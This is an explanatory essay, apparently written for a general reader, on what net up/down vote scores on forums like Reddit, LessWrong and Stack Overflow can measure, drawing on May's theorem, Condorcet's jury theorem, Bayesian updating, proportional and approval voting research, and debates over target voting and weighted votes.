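An older theorem applies when there are only two options. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) presents May's 1952 result that majority rule is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats the options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. If everybody votes on whether to keep or hide a comment, this is an argument for hiding comments with negative scores. The theorem gives no meaning to the difference between scores of 10 and 40. Grossi also covers a separate defence of majority voting as a way of finding the truth, which requires assumptions about how often voters are right.

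Other rules become reasonable when an ignored comment competes with a divisive one. Gonzalez, Laruelle and Solal (2019), in *Dilemma with approval and disapproval votes*, studied a large family of rules that differ only in how they settle this case. Suppose one comment has no votes and another has 60 upvotes and 40 downvotes. The ignored comment wins under a rule that ranks first by fewest downvotes, and the divisive one wins under a rule that ranks first by most upvotes. A third rule selects both, because each comment does better on one count. Under net votes, the divisive comment wins, but it would lose if the 60 and the 40 were swapped. This seems sensible if the people who didn't vote had no preference, but a new comment may have no votes because nobody has read it.

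### Can the total measure benefit?

Utilitarians judge an outcome by adding up the benefits and harms to everybody. A vote score is also a sum over people, but a score of 20 measures 20 units of benefit only if votes reflect benefit to the voter, a unit is worth the same for everyone, votes reflect how much each person gains or loses, and everyone affected votes.

Suppose 100 people read a comment. Sixty gain 1 unit each and vote up, while 40 lose 3 units each and vote down.

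score = 60 − 40 = +20

total benefit = (60 × 1) − (40 × 3) = −60

Everyone affected has voted honestly and in their own interest, and we assume the units are comparable. The score still has the wrong sign because votes don't measure the size of gains and losses, and the losers lost three times as much as the winners gained. If the 60 winners gain g on average and the 40 losers lose h, the total benefit is 60g − 40h, which is positive only if h is less than 1.5g. If gains and losses are the same size, the total benefit is g times the score.

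Researchers disagree about how often majority voting and utilitarianism favor different policies. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) discusses a choice between two policies when everyone must vote and votes for whichever benefits them more. Whether the majority's choice is also the utilitarian one depends on how benefits are distributed across the population. The theorist Marcus Pivato calls a distribution "concordant" if the two choices agree, and considers concordance a mild assumption. The 2024 paper treats this view as optimistic.

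Pivato's optimism seems fair for ordinary comments, since a dull one wastes only a few seconds of a reader's time and a good one brings a similarly small benefit. It seems less justified for a joke that mildly amuses most readers and humiliates a few, or for an obscure answer that saves three people a day's work and mildly annoys ten others.

More grades would help if people used them honestly. On a scale from −3 to +3, the 60 readers could give 1 and the 40 could give −3, for a score of −60. But people can exaggerate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, five voters grade candidates from 0 to 4, and A beats C by an average of 2.6 to 2.4. If one voter who honestly grades A 2 and C 3 changes those grades to 1 and 4, the averages swap and C wins. According to the encyclopedia, the number of grades also matters. With too few, a large minority with strong feelings can't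 override the majority, and with too many, a small vocal minority can do so easily.

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl developed, makes people pay to express strong preferences. Casting v votes costs v² dollars, so 5 votes cost $25, and the money is later shared among the voters. Each extra vote costs more than the last, so people stop buying when the next vote would cost more than they think it is worth. Someone with three times as much at stake buys about three times as many votes. In the example, the 40 losers would then outvote the 60 winners by about two to one. The encyclopedia reports two objections based on unequal wealth. One is that the result may not be better than majority rule by utilitarian standards, and the other is that buying votes may not be legitimate.

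Even with perfect grades, one person's units may not equal another's. If one reader gives a comment 3 because it made them laugh and another gives it 3 because it saved them an hour, adding the grades assumes that the laugh and the hour are worth the same. The encyclopedia sets this question aside when it discusses the benefits of grading. Even if giving everyone one vote is fair, that doesn't show that they benefit equally.

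People also don't always vote based on whether a comment benefited them personally. If 100 people upvote a comment because they think it helps the community, the score counts how many people hold that opinion, not how much the comment helps.

Finally, some of the people a post affects have no vote on it. Someone who finds a programming answer through a search engine may have no account on the site. The target of a cruel joke gets at most one vote, and none if they never visit the forum.

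### Benefit to whom?

Even a perfect measure of total benefit would leave out how the benefit is shared. According to *Optimal Voting* (2026), most research on the best voting rule tries to maximize the utilitarian total. Fewer papers study other standards, such as egalitarian welfare, which judges an outcome by how the worst-off person fares. A comment that benefits 99 readers by 1 unit each and harms one reader by 3 has a total benefit of 96, but its egalitarian value is −3. The paper cites earlier work showing that egalitarian welfare can't be written exactly as a sum with one term per voter, so adding up votes can't measure it exactly.

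Sharing also matters across a whole page. Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes*, note that the opinion-polling platform Pol.is also ranks contributions by net approval. They give an example with 100 voters, 27 candidates and 10 seats. The candidates could equally be comments competing for ten places at the top of a page:

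| | Group 1 (10 comments) | Group 2 (7 comments) | Group 3 (10 comments) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 readers | No vote | Up | Up |
| 40 readers | Up | Down | No vote |
| Score of each comment | +40 | +20 | +60 |

Ranking by net votes fills all ten places from group 3. The downvotes help by keeping out the comments that the 40 readers dislike, but those readers, two-fifths of the total, see none of the comments they upvoted.

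How many places the 40 deserve depends on what a downvote is worth. Kraiczy and colleagues consider two answers. If keeping out a comment you dislike is worth as much as getting one you like, the 40 have already received part of their share by blocking comments and may deserve fewer than four places. If everyone has a right to representation regardless of what they have blocked, the 40 still deserve four.

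Proportional Approval Voting, one of the rules the researchers adapt, gives a voter's first approved winner a value of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on. When this rule chooses between groups 1 and 3 using upvotes alone, it gives six places to group 3 and four to group 1. A seventh comment for the majority would add 60/7, or about 8.6, whereas a fourth for the minority adds 40/4, or 10. Net votes count a reader's tenth agreeable comment as much as the first. This probably overstates the benefit, since ten comments making the same point are rarely ten times as useful as one.

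### An electorate that keeps changing

In Alcantud and Laruelle's election, the same N voters judge every candidate, so each candidate's approvals, disapprovals and blanks add up to N. A thread has no fixed set of voters, and comments posted at nine in the morning and five in the afternoon have different readers, usually in different numbers. The axioms apply to candidates judged by a single electorate, so they don't justify comparing the scores of comments that had different readers.

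New comments can also change what people think of old ones. Alcantud and Laruelle note that removing a losing candidate doesn't change the winner under net votes, provided that voters keep the same opinions of the rest. On a programming site, people's opinions of an answer often depend on the other answers they've seen. An answer that looked excellent may look clumsy once someone posts a simpler one, but the earlier readers have already voted and most won't come back.

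Blanks cause more trouble. In Alcantud and Laruelle's rule, a 0 can mean indifference, abstention or "do not know", and someone who doesn't turn up counts as 0 on everything. Suppose an answer has 10 upvotes and 90 people didn't vote:

- If the 90 read it and didn't care, ten people benefited, and a score of 10 describes the situation well.
- If the 90 read it but couldn't tell whether the code worked, the ten may be the only people who tested it. The other 90 may benefit too once they run it.
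- If the 90 never scrolled down that far, they gained nothing from the answer, but perhaps all of them would have.

Net votes count a reader who hasn't seen an answer as zero. That is a fair record of what the reader has gained from the answer so far, but a poor estimate of what they would gain from seeing it, which matters more when a site decides what to show next.

Abstentions don't change net votes when the missing votes would have cancelled out. Members of the British Parliament from opposing parties sometimes agree that neither will vote, an arrangement called pairing. Two Reddit users who always disagree could do the same without changing any score, although they would change the approval ratios. If a comment would have had 11 upvotes and 1 downvote with both of them voting, their abstention would leave it with 10 upvotes and no downvotes, raising its ratio from 92 to 100 per cent.

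### Voting towards a target

The utilitarian reading assumes that people vote on the comment and ignore its current score, but people with a particular total in mind vote to move the score towards it. A LessWrong user started the discussion *do you vote based on what you think total karma should be* after giving a strong downvote, which counts for more than an ordinary one, to a post they would have weakly upvoted if its score had been lower.

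Suppose 100 readers like a comment. Sixty think it deserves a score of 5, and 40 think it deserves 50. If they all ignore the current score, they all upvote and the comment gets 100, twice the highest score any of them thinks it deserves.

Suppose they now vote to move the score towards their targets, and can change their votes whenever they like. Everyone wants the score to rise while it is below 5. Once it passes 5, the 60 want it to fall and can outvote the other 40, so it settles at 5. For instance, the 40 readers who want 50 might all upvote, while 35 of the rest downvote a comment they like and 25 leave their votes blank.

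A defender of this practice argued in the thread that the score settles at the median target, the one in the middle when all the targets are put in order. That is true in this example and a good approximation when voters greatly outnumber the points in dispute, but it isn't true in general, because each person has only one vote. Once the score stops moving, everyone who wants it higher is upvoting and everyone who wants it lower is downvoting. The score therefore equals the size of the first group minus the size of the second, plus or minus any votes from people who are already satisfied. If 100 readers have the targets 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, the score settles at 34, although the median is about 50. Sixty-six readers want a higher score and 33 want a lower one, a difference of 33, and the one satisfied reader adds an upvote. With 10,000 readers, 100 for each target, the score settles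 at 50.

The defender mainly argued that voting towards a target score better reflects how strongly readers feel about a post. If 100 readers vote without regard to the current score, a post that everyone finds barely worth an upvote gets 100, while a post that half of them consider extremely important gets 50. If they vote towards a target score, the mediocre post stops at a low score.

Whether the important post then rises above it depends on the other half of the readers. One critic pointed out that if those readers got nothing from the post and vote to bring its score to 0, they will cancel the enthusiasts' votes and leave it near 0. A user who votes towards targets replied that they usually don't vote in that situation, because others may have found the post valuable. The critic saw an odd incentive in this, because a reader who finds a high-scoring post slightly useful will downvote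 it, while a reader who finds it useless won't vote. An author may therefore score higher by boring half the audience than by mildly pleasing it.

Target voting also captures less intensity than its defender suggested. In the example with 60 and 40 readers, the average target is 23. If the 40 enthusiasts wanted 5,000 instead of 50, the average would be 2,003, but the score would still be 5. One advantage is that nobody can raise the score by exaggerating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument for electing the candidate with the highest median grade, although voters who care mainly about who wins can sometimes gain by misreporting their grades.

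Other objections in the thread were about honesty and the shared meaning of a vote. One user called these "spitevotes" and was angriest about people who upvote a comment they think is stupid because −10 seems too harsh. The user argued that feedback should be genuine, and that a crowd can't be wise if too many of its members are thinking about what the others think. Another pointed out that the community defines a vote as a wish to see more or less of something. On this view, people who quietly use votes for another purpose increase their own influence and reduce everyone else's.

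A contributor who works on LessWrong, speaking personally, replied that "more" must mean more than some existing amount. The score affects how long posts stay on the home page and whether comments are collapsed, so someone who thinks a post has had enough attention can reasonably stop supporting it. The contributor also worried that if everyone ignored the score, mildly bad comments would end up at −80, which would feel very punishing. The critic doubted that scores would fall that low, because people have different standards and tend to use downvotes sparingly.

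The complaint that the result depends on who votes first is harder to answer. In another LessWrong discussion, *karma votes blind to or accounting for score*, a user imagined five people who like an article and five who like it but think it deserves a score of no more than 5. The score ends at 5 if the first group votes before the second, and at 10 if it votes after. The user also imagined a crackpot article that 20 people want to downvote, 20 think should have exactly 0, and five like. Its final score can be anywhere from −20 to +5, depending on the order of the votes.

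If everybody kept revising their votes, these articles would settle at 5 and 0 whatever the order. But few people want to revisit old discussions to adjust their votes. One proposal was for users to state a target score and let the site adjust their votes as other people voted. Another was a "mehvote", which would pull a score towards zero without making it negative. It would also let readers show that they had read something and found it mediocre, which they can't do by not voting.

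Voting to move a comment's score towards a target seems legitimate where everyone knows about it, since people who want a comment to rank lower are entitled to vote that way. Readers have more difficulty interpreting the score when only some people vote this way. Suppose 100 people like a comment and all think it deserves a score of 5, but 60 of them upvote it regardless of its current score. If the other 40 downvote to bring the total down, the comment gets 20. If those 40 abstain because they are unwilling to downvote something they like, it gets 60.

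## Net votes as evidence that something is true

If everyone votes on whether a comment's claim is true, the score shows how many more voters believe the claim than disbelieve it. Whether this should persuade anyone else depends on how often the voters are right and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct answer, and this probability is the voter's competence. The theorem assumes that p is above one half and that the voters are independent, so that, given the truth, one voter's error doesn't make another's more likely. The majority of a larger group is then more likely to be right than the majority of a smaller one, and the probability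 of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows. (Group sizes are odd, to avoid ties.)

If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time (p = 0.6), the majority is right 65 per cent of the time with 3 voters, 75 per cent with 11, and 98 per cent with 101.

The proof in Grossi's lecture notes shows why adding two voters helps. They can change the result only if the existing majority is ahead by a single vote. They correct the result if that majority is wrong and both of them are right, and they make it wrong if the majority is right and both of them are wrong. If each voter has probability p of being right, the ratio of corrections to new errors is p to 1 − p. When p is 0.6, there are three corrections for every two new errors.

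### From a majority to a score

The theorem gives the chance that a majority will choose the correct answer. Readers can already see the votes and want to know whether the claim is true. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, used Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how likely the claim is to be true given the votes.

Suppose a claim has u upvotes and d downvotes.

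1. If the claim is true, each upvote has probability p and each downvote has probability 1 − p. The probability of these votes is p^u × (1 − p)^d.
2. If the claim is false, the upvoters are the ones who are wrong, and the probability is (1 − p)^u × p^d.
3. Dividing the first probability by the second gives (p/(1 − p))^(u − d). This is how many times more likely the votes are if the claim is true.
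4. By Bayes's theorem, the odds that the claim is true are the odds before the vote multiplied by this number.

In logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition:

log odds after the vote = log odds before + net votes × ln(p/(1 − p))

If p is 0.6, each net upvote multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If a claim was as likely to be true as false before the vote, a score of +8 raises its odds to 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1, which is a probability of 96 per cent.

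Condorcet's own formula left out the odds that a claim is true before anyone votes, and List restored them. If only 1 in 100 claims of this kind is true, the same +8 means the claim has only a 21 per cent chance of being true. The table uses List's figures for the net score that makes a claim 99 per cent certain.

| Competence of each voter | Net score needed if the claim starts at 50% | Net score needed if it starts at 1% |
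| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.51 | 115 | 230 |
| 0.55 | 23 | 46 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 23 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 5 |

The formula includes neither the total number of votes nor the approval ratio. In List's example, a vote of 507 to 493 is better evidence than one of 12 to 0, because the first margin is 14 and the second is 12. This result is a better defence of net votes than the practical reasons Stack Overflow gave for keeping them.

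A fixed approval ratio can be a poor test of truth. Suppose a site marks a claim as reliable once two-thirds of voters approve of it. If each voter has a 60 per cent chance of judging a claim correctly, about 60 per cent will approve of a true claim, so in a large crowd true claims will almost never reach two-thirds. List proved that requiring a fixed margin of votes avoids this problem.

### When nobody knows how good the voters are

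Few people would find 507 to 493 more convincing than 12 to 0. One good reason is that we rarely know p, and the votes are evidence about its value.

A claim with 8 upvotes and no downvotes has the same score, +8, as a claim with 104 upvotes and 96 downvotes. If we know that each voter has a probability p = 0.6 of being right, both results give odds of 26 to 1 in favor of the claim. But if 200 such voters judged a true claim, we would expect about 120 upvotes. Getting only 104 suggests that the question was too hard for them and that p is close to one half, in which case a margin of 8 is very weak evidence.

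Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, built this reasoning into the jury model. They start by treating every value of p between one half and 1 as equally likely, then use the votes to update their beliefs about p and about the claim together. Applying their model to four votes with the same score gives these odds:

| Votes | Odds if p is known to be 0.6 | Odds if p is unknown |
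| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 to 0 | 26 to 1 | 511 to 1 |
| 14 to 6 | 26 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 54 to 46 | 26 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 104 to 96 | 26 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |

Romeijn and Atkinson showed that if the margin stays the same while the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong rises towards one half. If the majority's share of the vote stays the same, that chance falls towards zero. Sixty per cent approval from 1,000 people is therefore much better evidence than the same percentage from ten.

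The figure of 511 to 1 is too high for most websites, because it assumes that voters are right at least half the time and may well be right almost every time. Romeijn and Atkinson also point out that a small group may be unanimous because of groupthink. If a crowd were as likely to have a competence of 0.3 as 0.7, unanimity would not be evidence for either answer.

### When most voters are wrong

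If p is below one half, p/(1 − p) is less than 1 and each net upvote makes the claim less likely to be true. With p at 0.4, a score of +8 gives odds of 26 to 1 against the claim. Adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and a majority of 101 such voters is right only 2 per cent of the time.

Most voters can be wrong about popular misconceptions and about specialist questions where a wrong answer looks right. It is hard to believe that people could be wrong most of the time in general. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, notes that anyone who noticed this about themselves could do better by voting for whatever seemed wrong. But they would need a record of past mistakes to notice it. A voter who falls for one trick question has no such record, and readers can't tell from a high score whether the question was a trick.

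### How many independent votes are there?

Voters who make the same mistakes add less information than their number suggests. Let r be the correlation between any two voters being right, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. If n voters all have the same competence, the equivalent number of independent voters is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 100 voters and a correlation of r = 0.1 between their votes, the share of correct votes varies from question to question as much as it would with 100/10.9, or about 9, independent voters. Adding more people hardly helps, because this equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 here.

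A rough adjustment is to divide the score by 10.9 as well. A vote of 60 to 40 has a score of +20. If p were 0.6 and the votes were independent, that score would give odds of more than 3,000 to 1. After the adjustment, the odds are about 2 to 1.

Keeping votes secret doesn't guarantee that they are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes can be correlated even when voters don't influence each other, because they share evidence, concepts and surroundings. For example, programmers who consult the same outdated manual will tend to approve the same outdated answer. Votes can also be correlated because people copy the votes they see.

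Discussion among voters doesn't necessarily make their votes weaker evidence. In *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*, Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989) debated what Condorcet's theorem implies about Rousseau, who wrote that well-informed citizens would always find the general will if they didn't communicate with each other. Estlund argued that the danger lies in voters deferring to each other, not in their communicating. If a reply under an answer points out a bug, voters who check it for themselves become more competent, while those who just trust the reply's author are in effect letting that person vote for them.

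Estlund also asked what happens when people vote in blocs. A bloc that decides its position by majority vote may be more competent than its members, but it leaves fewer independent voters. He thought nobody had properly studied which effect is larger. In one simple case, nine independent voters, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, reach the right majority 73 per cent of the time. If they form three blocs of three, and each bloc votes as its majority decides, the figure falls slightly to 72 per cent. If each bloc instead follows a leader who is no better than the others, it falls to 65 per cent.

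### Should some people's votes count for more?

The formula so far gives every voter the same competence. If voters differ but are still independent, each vote multiplies or divides the odds by p/(1 − p), where p is that voter's competence. The best weight for a vote is therefore ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Voter's competence | Best weight |
| --- | --- |
| 0.4 | −0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
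| 0.9 | 2.20 |

One voter who is right 90 per cent of the time outweighs five who are right 60 per cent of the time, but not six. Counting their votes equally can waste the better voter's knowledge. If that voter and two of the others decide by majority, the group is right 79 per cent of the time, less often than the better voter alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such differences in accuracy the main threat to the idea that larger groups make better decisions.

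Some sites give certain users stronger votes. A user named Henry questioned this system on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. Henry's ordinary votes counted for 2 points and strong votes for 6, compared with 1 and 2 for users with between 10 and 100 karma. Henry reported the justification that people with more karma probably have better judgement and are less likely to be trolls or to be using fake accounts.

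Suppose a newcomer whose vote is worth 1 is right 60 per cent of the time. A vote worth 2 has the correct weight if the voter is right 69 per cent of the time, and a vote worth 6 if the voter is right 92 per cent of the time. One person in the discussion had a strong vote worth 9, which would require 97 per cent. An experienced user could plausibly reach 69 per cent, but the higher figures are believable only if people save strong votes for claims they have good reason to be sure about.

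The forum doesn't require this. Its guidelines recommend a strong upvote for reasons such as that reading a post will help people do good or that many more people might benefit from seeing it. Those are reasons to think a post is important, but they don't show that the voter is unusually likely to be right about it. The user with the 9-point vote also pointed out that someone with only 100 karma could have more influence over scores by using strong votes more often. In that user's example, three strong downvotes of 9, 8 and 7 points outweigh nine ordinary upvotes of 2 points each, so a post that three-quarters of voters like ends up at −6.

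Karma is also an indirect measure of competence, since it comes from other people's votes. Henry worried that people with popular views would gain karma, and with it more power to reward those views. Another user proposed basing a vote's strength on how many different people had upvoted and downvoted the voter, so that a faction couldn't keep increasing its power by repeatedly upvoting its members. Defenders of the system replied that the users with the most karma disagree with each other a lot, that controversial posts still do well, and that the system makes moderation easier.

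Even if the defenders are right, recognizing a worthwhile post is a different skill from recognizing a true claim. The formula also assumes that voters make mistakes independently, but people who have read each other's posts for years probably share some mistakes, so their votes should count for less than their individual competence suggests. A modest bonus for experience seems reasonable on a site where karma comes mostly from answers that people can check, but a sixfold advantage needs evidence that these voters have been right far more often.

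Critics also object that giving competent people more political power is unfair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Estlund's later argument against "epistocracy", or rule by a small body of competent citizens, accepts that some people are more competent. But he says nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so people without a vote could rightly object to being ruled by them. The fairness objection matters less on a forum, where a user with a weak vote can still reply or leave, but it is just as hard to identify who is competent there.

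### What a downvote is worth

In the basic formula, one downvote cancels one upvote. This is correct only if everybody votes and voters are as good at spotting false claims as true ones. On real sites, many readers don't vote and downvotes are often rare.

Suppose 50 per cent of readers upvote a correct answer and 2 per cent downvote it, while 40 per cent upvote a wrong answer and 10 per cent downvote it. An upvote multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 50/40, or 1.25. A downvote multiplies them by 2/10, or 0.2. The natural logarithms of these factors are +0.22 and −1.61, so one downvote offsets about seven upvotes.

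If the answer started with even odds of being correct, 8 upvotes and no downvotes raise them to 6 to 1 in favour. Ten upvotes and 2 downvotes give the same score of +8 but make the odds nearly 3 to 1 against. Silence is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, since 48 per cent of readers don't vote on a correct answer and 50 per cent don't vote on a wrong one. Each silent reader multiplies the odds of the answer being correct by 0.96, so 17 of them cut the odds in half. The calculations for 8 and 10 upvotes leave out silent readers, as anyone who doesn't know how many people saw the answer would have to.

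List reached a similar conclusion for juries in which everybody votes. If jurors are more likely to approve a true claim than to reject a false one, a fixed margin of approval becomes weaker evidence as votes accumulate on both sides, and eventually counts against the claim. This is because a disapproval from someone who approves of nearly everything is stronger evidence than an approval. If jurors are more likely to reject a false claim than to approve a true one, the same margin becomes stronger evidence as votes accumulate.

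On a site without downvotes, readers need to know how many people could have voted. Allouche, Lang and Yger (2022), in *Multi-winner Approval Voting Goes Epistemic*, studied voters who mark every option they think is correct. In one of their examples, each voter approves a correct option with probability 0.7 and an incorrect one with probability 0.4. Each approval then multiplies the odds that an option is correct by 1.75 (0.7/0.4), and each missing approval multiplies them by 0.5 (0.3/0.6). If the odds start even, 5 approvals from 6 voters bring them to about 8 to 1 in favor, while 5 approvals from 10 voters bring them to about 2 to 1 against.

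Allouche and colleagues' scoring rule treats prior knowledge like an extra voter. An option that had a 60 per cent chance of being correct before the vote starts with the equivalent of about a third of an approval.

### Voting for several answers at once

A thread often contains several competing answers, and a reader can upvote more than one. In 2015, Ariel Procaccia and Nisarg Shah examined whether counting approvals is the best way to identify the truly best option when every voter approves the same number of options. They found that it depends on the kinds of mistakes voters make.

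Counting votes works well when voters are equally reliable and their mistakes don't favour any particular option. It can fail when one option attracts votes whether or not it is correct. For example, 60 per cent of readers might upvote a neatly formatted answer regardless of its accuracy, while 50 per cent upvote a plain answer if it is correct and only 10 per cent if it is wrong. If 60 out of 100 readers upvote the neat answer and 50 upvote the plain one, the plain answer's votes are strong evidence that it is correct, while the neat answer's votes are no evidence of its accuracy, even though there are more of them.

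When voters can approve as many options as they like, the number they approve may indicate how much they know. *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (Allouche, Lang and Yger, 2021) gives the example of people trying to identify a language from a recording. Someone who approves only Arabic and Hebrew probably knows more than someone who approves Arabic, Hebrew, Persian and Turkish.

In one of their models, exactly one of m options is correct. A voter with competence p approves the correct option with probability p and each wrong option with probability 1 − p. On average, the voter approves

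p + (m − 1) × (1 − p) = (m − 1) − (m − 2) × p

options. With six options, a voter whose competence is 0.9 approves 1.4 on average, and one whose competence is 0.6 approves 2.6. Allouche and colleagues then reverse the calculation, estimating each voter's competence from the number of options approved and weighting the vote by ln(p/(1 − p)). A second model leads to a simpler rule, in which each approval counts as 1 divided by the number of options the voter approved.

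| Options approved, out of 6 | Estimated competence | Weight from estimated competence | Weight under the simpler rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −1.10 | 1/4 |

A voter who approves only one option would have an estimated competence of 1 and an infinite weight, so the researchers cap the estimate just below 1.

They tested both rules on data from earlier experiments in which people labelled images in three tasks, on animals, textures and languages. The animal and texture tasks each had 16 questions with six options, and the language task had 25 questions with eight options. In all three tasks, an option picked at random from a voter's approvals was more likely to be correct if the voter had approved few options. The simpler rule was slightly more accurate than ordinary counting, especially with few voters. Weighting by estimated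 competence was clearly more accurate for animals and languages, particularly with larger groups, but not for textures.

Allouche and colleagues warn that their methods may fail if people don't answer truthfully, or if many non-experts are overconfident and the experts are cautious. Applying the methods to a website raises further problems. Participants in the experiments had a fixed list of options for each question, whereas someone who upvotes one answer in a thread may not have read the others. A programming question can also have several correct answers, so a person who upvotes four of them may know the subject well. And if a site gave more weight to people who upvote less, users could gain influence by withholding upvotes from good answers.

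### Can both assumptions be true?

Dietrich's main objection to the jury theorem is that its two assumptions, competence and independence, are reasonable only under different interpretations of probability.

If we fix all the circumstances of one particular question, including the evidence that everyone has seen, voters differ only in private ways, such as how well they slept or how carefully they read. It is then plausible that their votes are independent. But competence now means a voter's chance of getting this particular question right, which may be below one half if the evidence is misleading. In Dietrich's example, an innocent defendant cries out "I am guilty" to protect the real murderer. The jurors would have to know who committed the murder to know that this evidence was misleading.

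If a question is drawn at random from a large class, such as all criminal trials, voters are plausibly right more than half the time, because misleading evidence is the exception. But their votes are not independent. If we learn that 99 out of 100 voters got a question wrong, we should suspect that the evidence was misleading and expect the last voter to be wrong too.

One reply is to assume less about competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a theorem that allows voters to do badly on some questions, as long as they do well at least as often and by as much. For example, a 60 per cent chance of being right must be at least as common as a 40 per cent chance. If votes are also independent once the circumstances are fixed, larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability generally levels off below 100 per cent. Dietrich and List had earlier proved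 a similar result for jurors who share the same evidence. As the jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

This sets a limit on what a high score can show. Suppose a crowd has a competence of 0.6 on nine questions out of ten and 0.4 on the tenth, and readers can't tell which kind of question they are looking at. If a claim starts with even odds, a score of +8 raises them to about 7 to 1, compared with 26 to 1 if the crowd's competence were always 0.6. A score of +20 raises them to almost 9 to 1, and no score can raise them past 9 to 1. A score of +1,000 is therefore hardly better evidence than +20, because more votes from the same people can't show whether the question is one they tend to get wrong.

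Votes can provide stronger evidence that something is true when voters bring new evidence. The encyclopedia describes a case in which each voter gathers their own, such as doctors who run separate tests on the same patient. Programmers who each run the code in an answer come close to this. But if they all use the same version of Python, they will all miss a bug that appears only in another version.

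### Voters who answer different questions

The jury theorem also needs a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judgements of taste may have no correct answer, and that philosophers disagree about whether moral judgements have one. It defends the theorem by arguing that moral facts don't have to be independent of human beings. A society's existing shared standards could provide a correct answer, as long as the vote itself doesn't create it. According to the encyclopedia, the more serious problem in politics is often that the question is ambiguous, since an election can be about either the public good or citizens' preferences.

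Estlund argued that if most citizens vote on what is good for the country while members of a faction vote on what is good for the faction, adding up their votes doesn't pool their knowledge, because they are answering different questions. Websites have the same problem when some people vote on whether a post is accurate and others on whether they agree with it.

Suppose 100 people vote on a claim. Half of them judge its accuracy, with a competence of 0.7. The other half vote on agreement.

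| Claim | Upvotes from people judging accuracy | Upvotes from people voting on agreement | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, but 80% share the view | 15 of 50 | 40 of 50 | +10 |
| True, but 20% share the view | 35 of 50 | 10 of 50 | −10 |

The false claim scores 20 points higher than the true one, although half of the voters try to judge accuracy and are fairly good at it. Someone who knew how popular each view was could correct for this. In this example, a false claim that fits a popular view should score +10 and a true one +50, so a score of +10 for such a claim is evidence that it is false.

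### Voters who like to be right

*When Voters Like to be Right* (Midjord, Barraquer and Valasek, 2021) shows that giving voters a personal reason to get the answer right can make their votes worthless as evidence.

In their example, a large committee chooses between options A and B. Everyone knows beforehand that A has a 4 in 5 chance of being right. Each member also gets a private clue, which points to the right option 3 times out of 4. If a member's clue points to B, it divides the 4 to 1 odds in favour of A by 3, leaving 4 to 3. A is still more likely to be right, with a probability of 57 per cent.

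If each member wants their own vote to be correct, they all vote for A, whatever their clue. The committee is then right 80 per cent of the time, no better than without any clues. If everyone had followed their own clue, about three-quarters of a large committee would have voted for the right option, and the majority would almost certainly have been correct.

Members who care only about the committee's decision vote differently. Their votes matter only if the others are tied, so they should vote as if that were the case. Those with a clue for A vote for A, while those with a clue for B sometimes vote for B and sometimes for A. Because some people with a clue for B vote for A, a tie means that more than half of the others had a clue for B. This makes it reasonable to vote for B some of the time, and a large committee again almost always chooses correctly.

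In a large group, even a tiny reward for being right outweighs this reasoning, because a single vote is very unlikely to break a tie. Midjord and colleagues found that, with reasonable numbers, committees of fewer than thirty can lose all their members' private information this way.

Most websites give voters no points for being right, but voters may still enjoy being right and so vote for whatever already seems likely. A site that gave more weight to the votes of people with a good record of accuracy would add another incentive to do this. If 1,000 people voted this way on a claim that everyone already thought was 80 per cent likely to be true, it could score +1,000 and still be only 80 per cent likely.

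## How visibility and early votes change the score

Suppose 10,000 people see comment A, which scores +200, and 500 people see comment B, which scores +150. A scores higher, but it gained only 2 points per 100 viewers, while B gained 30. At that rate, B would score +3,000 if 10,000 people saw it.

A contribution's exposure is the number of people who saw it and could have voted on it. In symbols,

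score = exposure × (share of viewers who upvote − share who downvote)

Earlier votes can change both parts of this product. On a site that ranks by score, an upvote moves a comment up the page, so more people see it and vote on it. These extra votes raise the score of a comment that most voters like and lower the score of one that most voters dislike. The displayed total may also sway people who have seen the comment into upvoting something they would otherwise have ignored. Unlike extra exposure, this herding undermines the independence that makes a large score good evidence of truth.

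Articles can differ greatly in exposure because few users look past the first page. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) compared Hacker News articles that entered the site's main ranking with exactly 3 upvotes, within 30 minutes of submission. Their starting positions depended on the scores and ages of the other articles in the ranking at the time. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

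### Adding one vote at random

Good comments tend to get upvotes both early and late, so a run of upvotes doesn't show that the early ones caused the later ones. Researchers can test whether early votes affect later ones by adding votes to randomly chosen comments.

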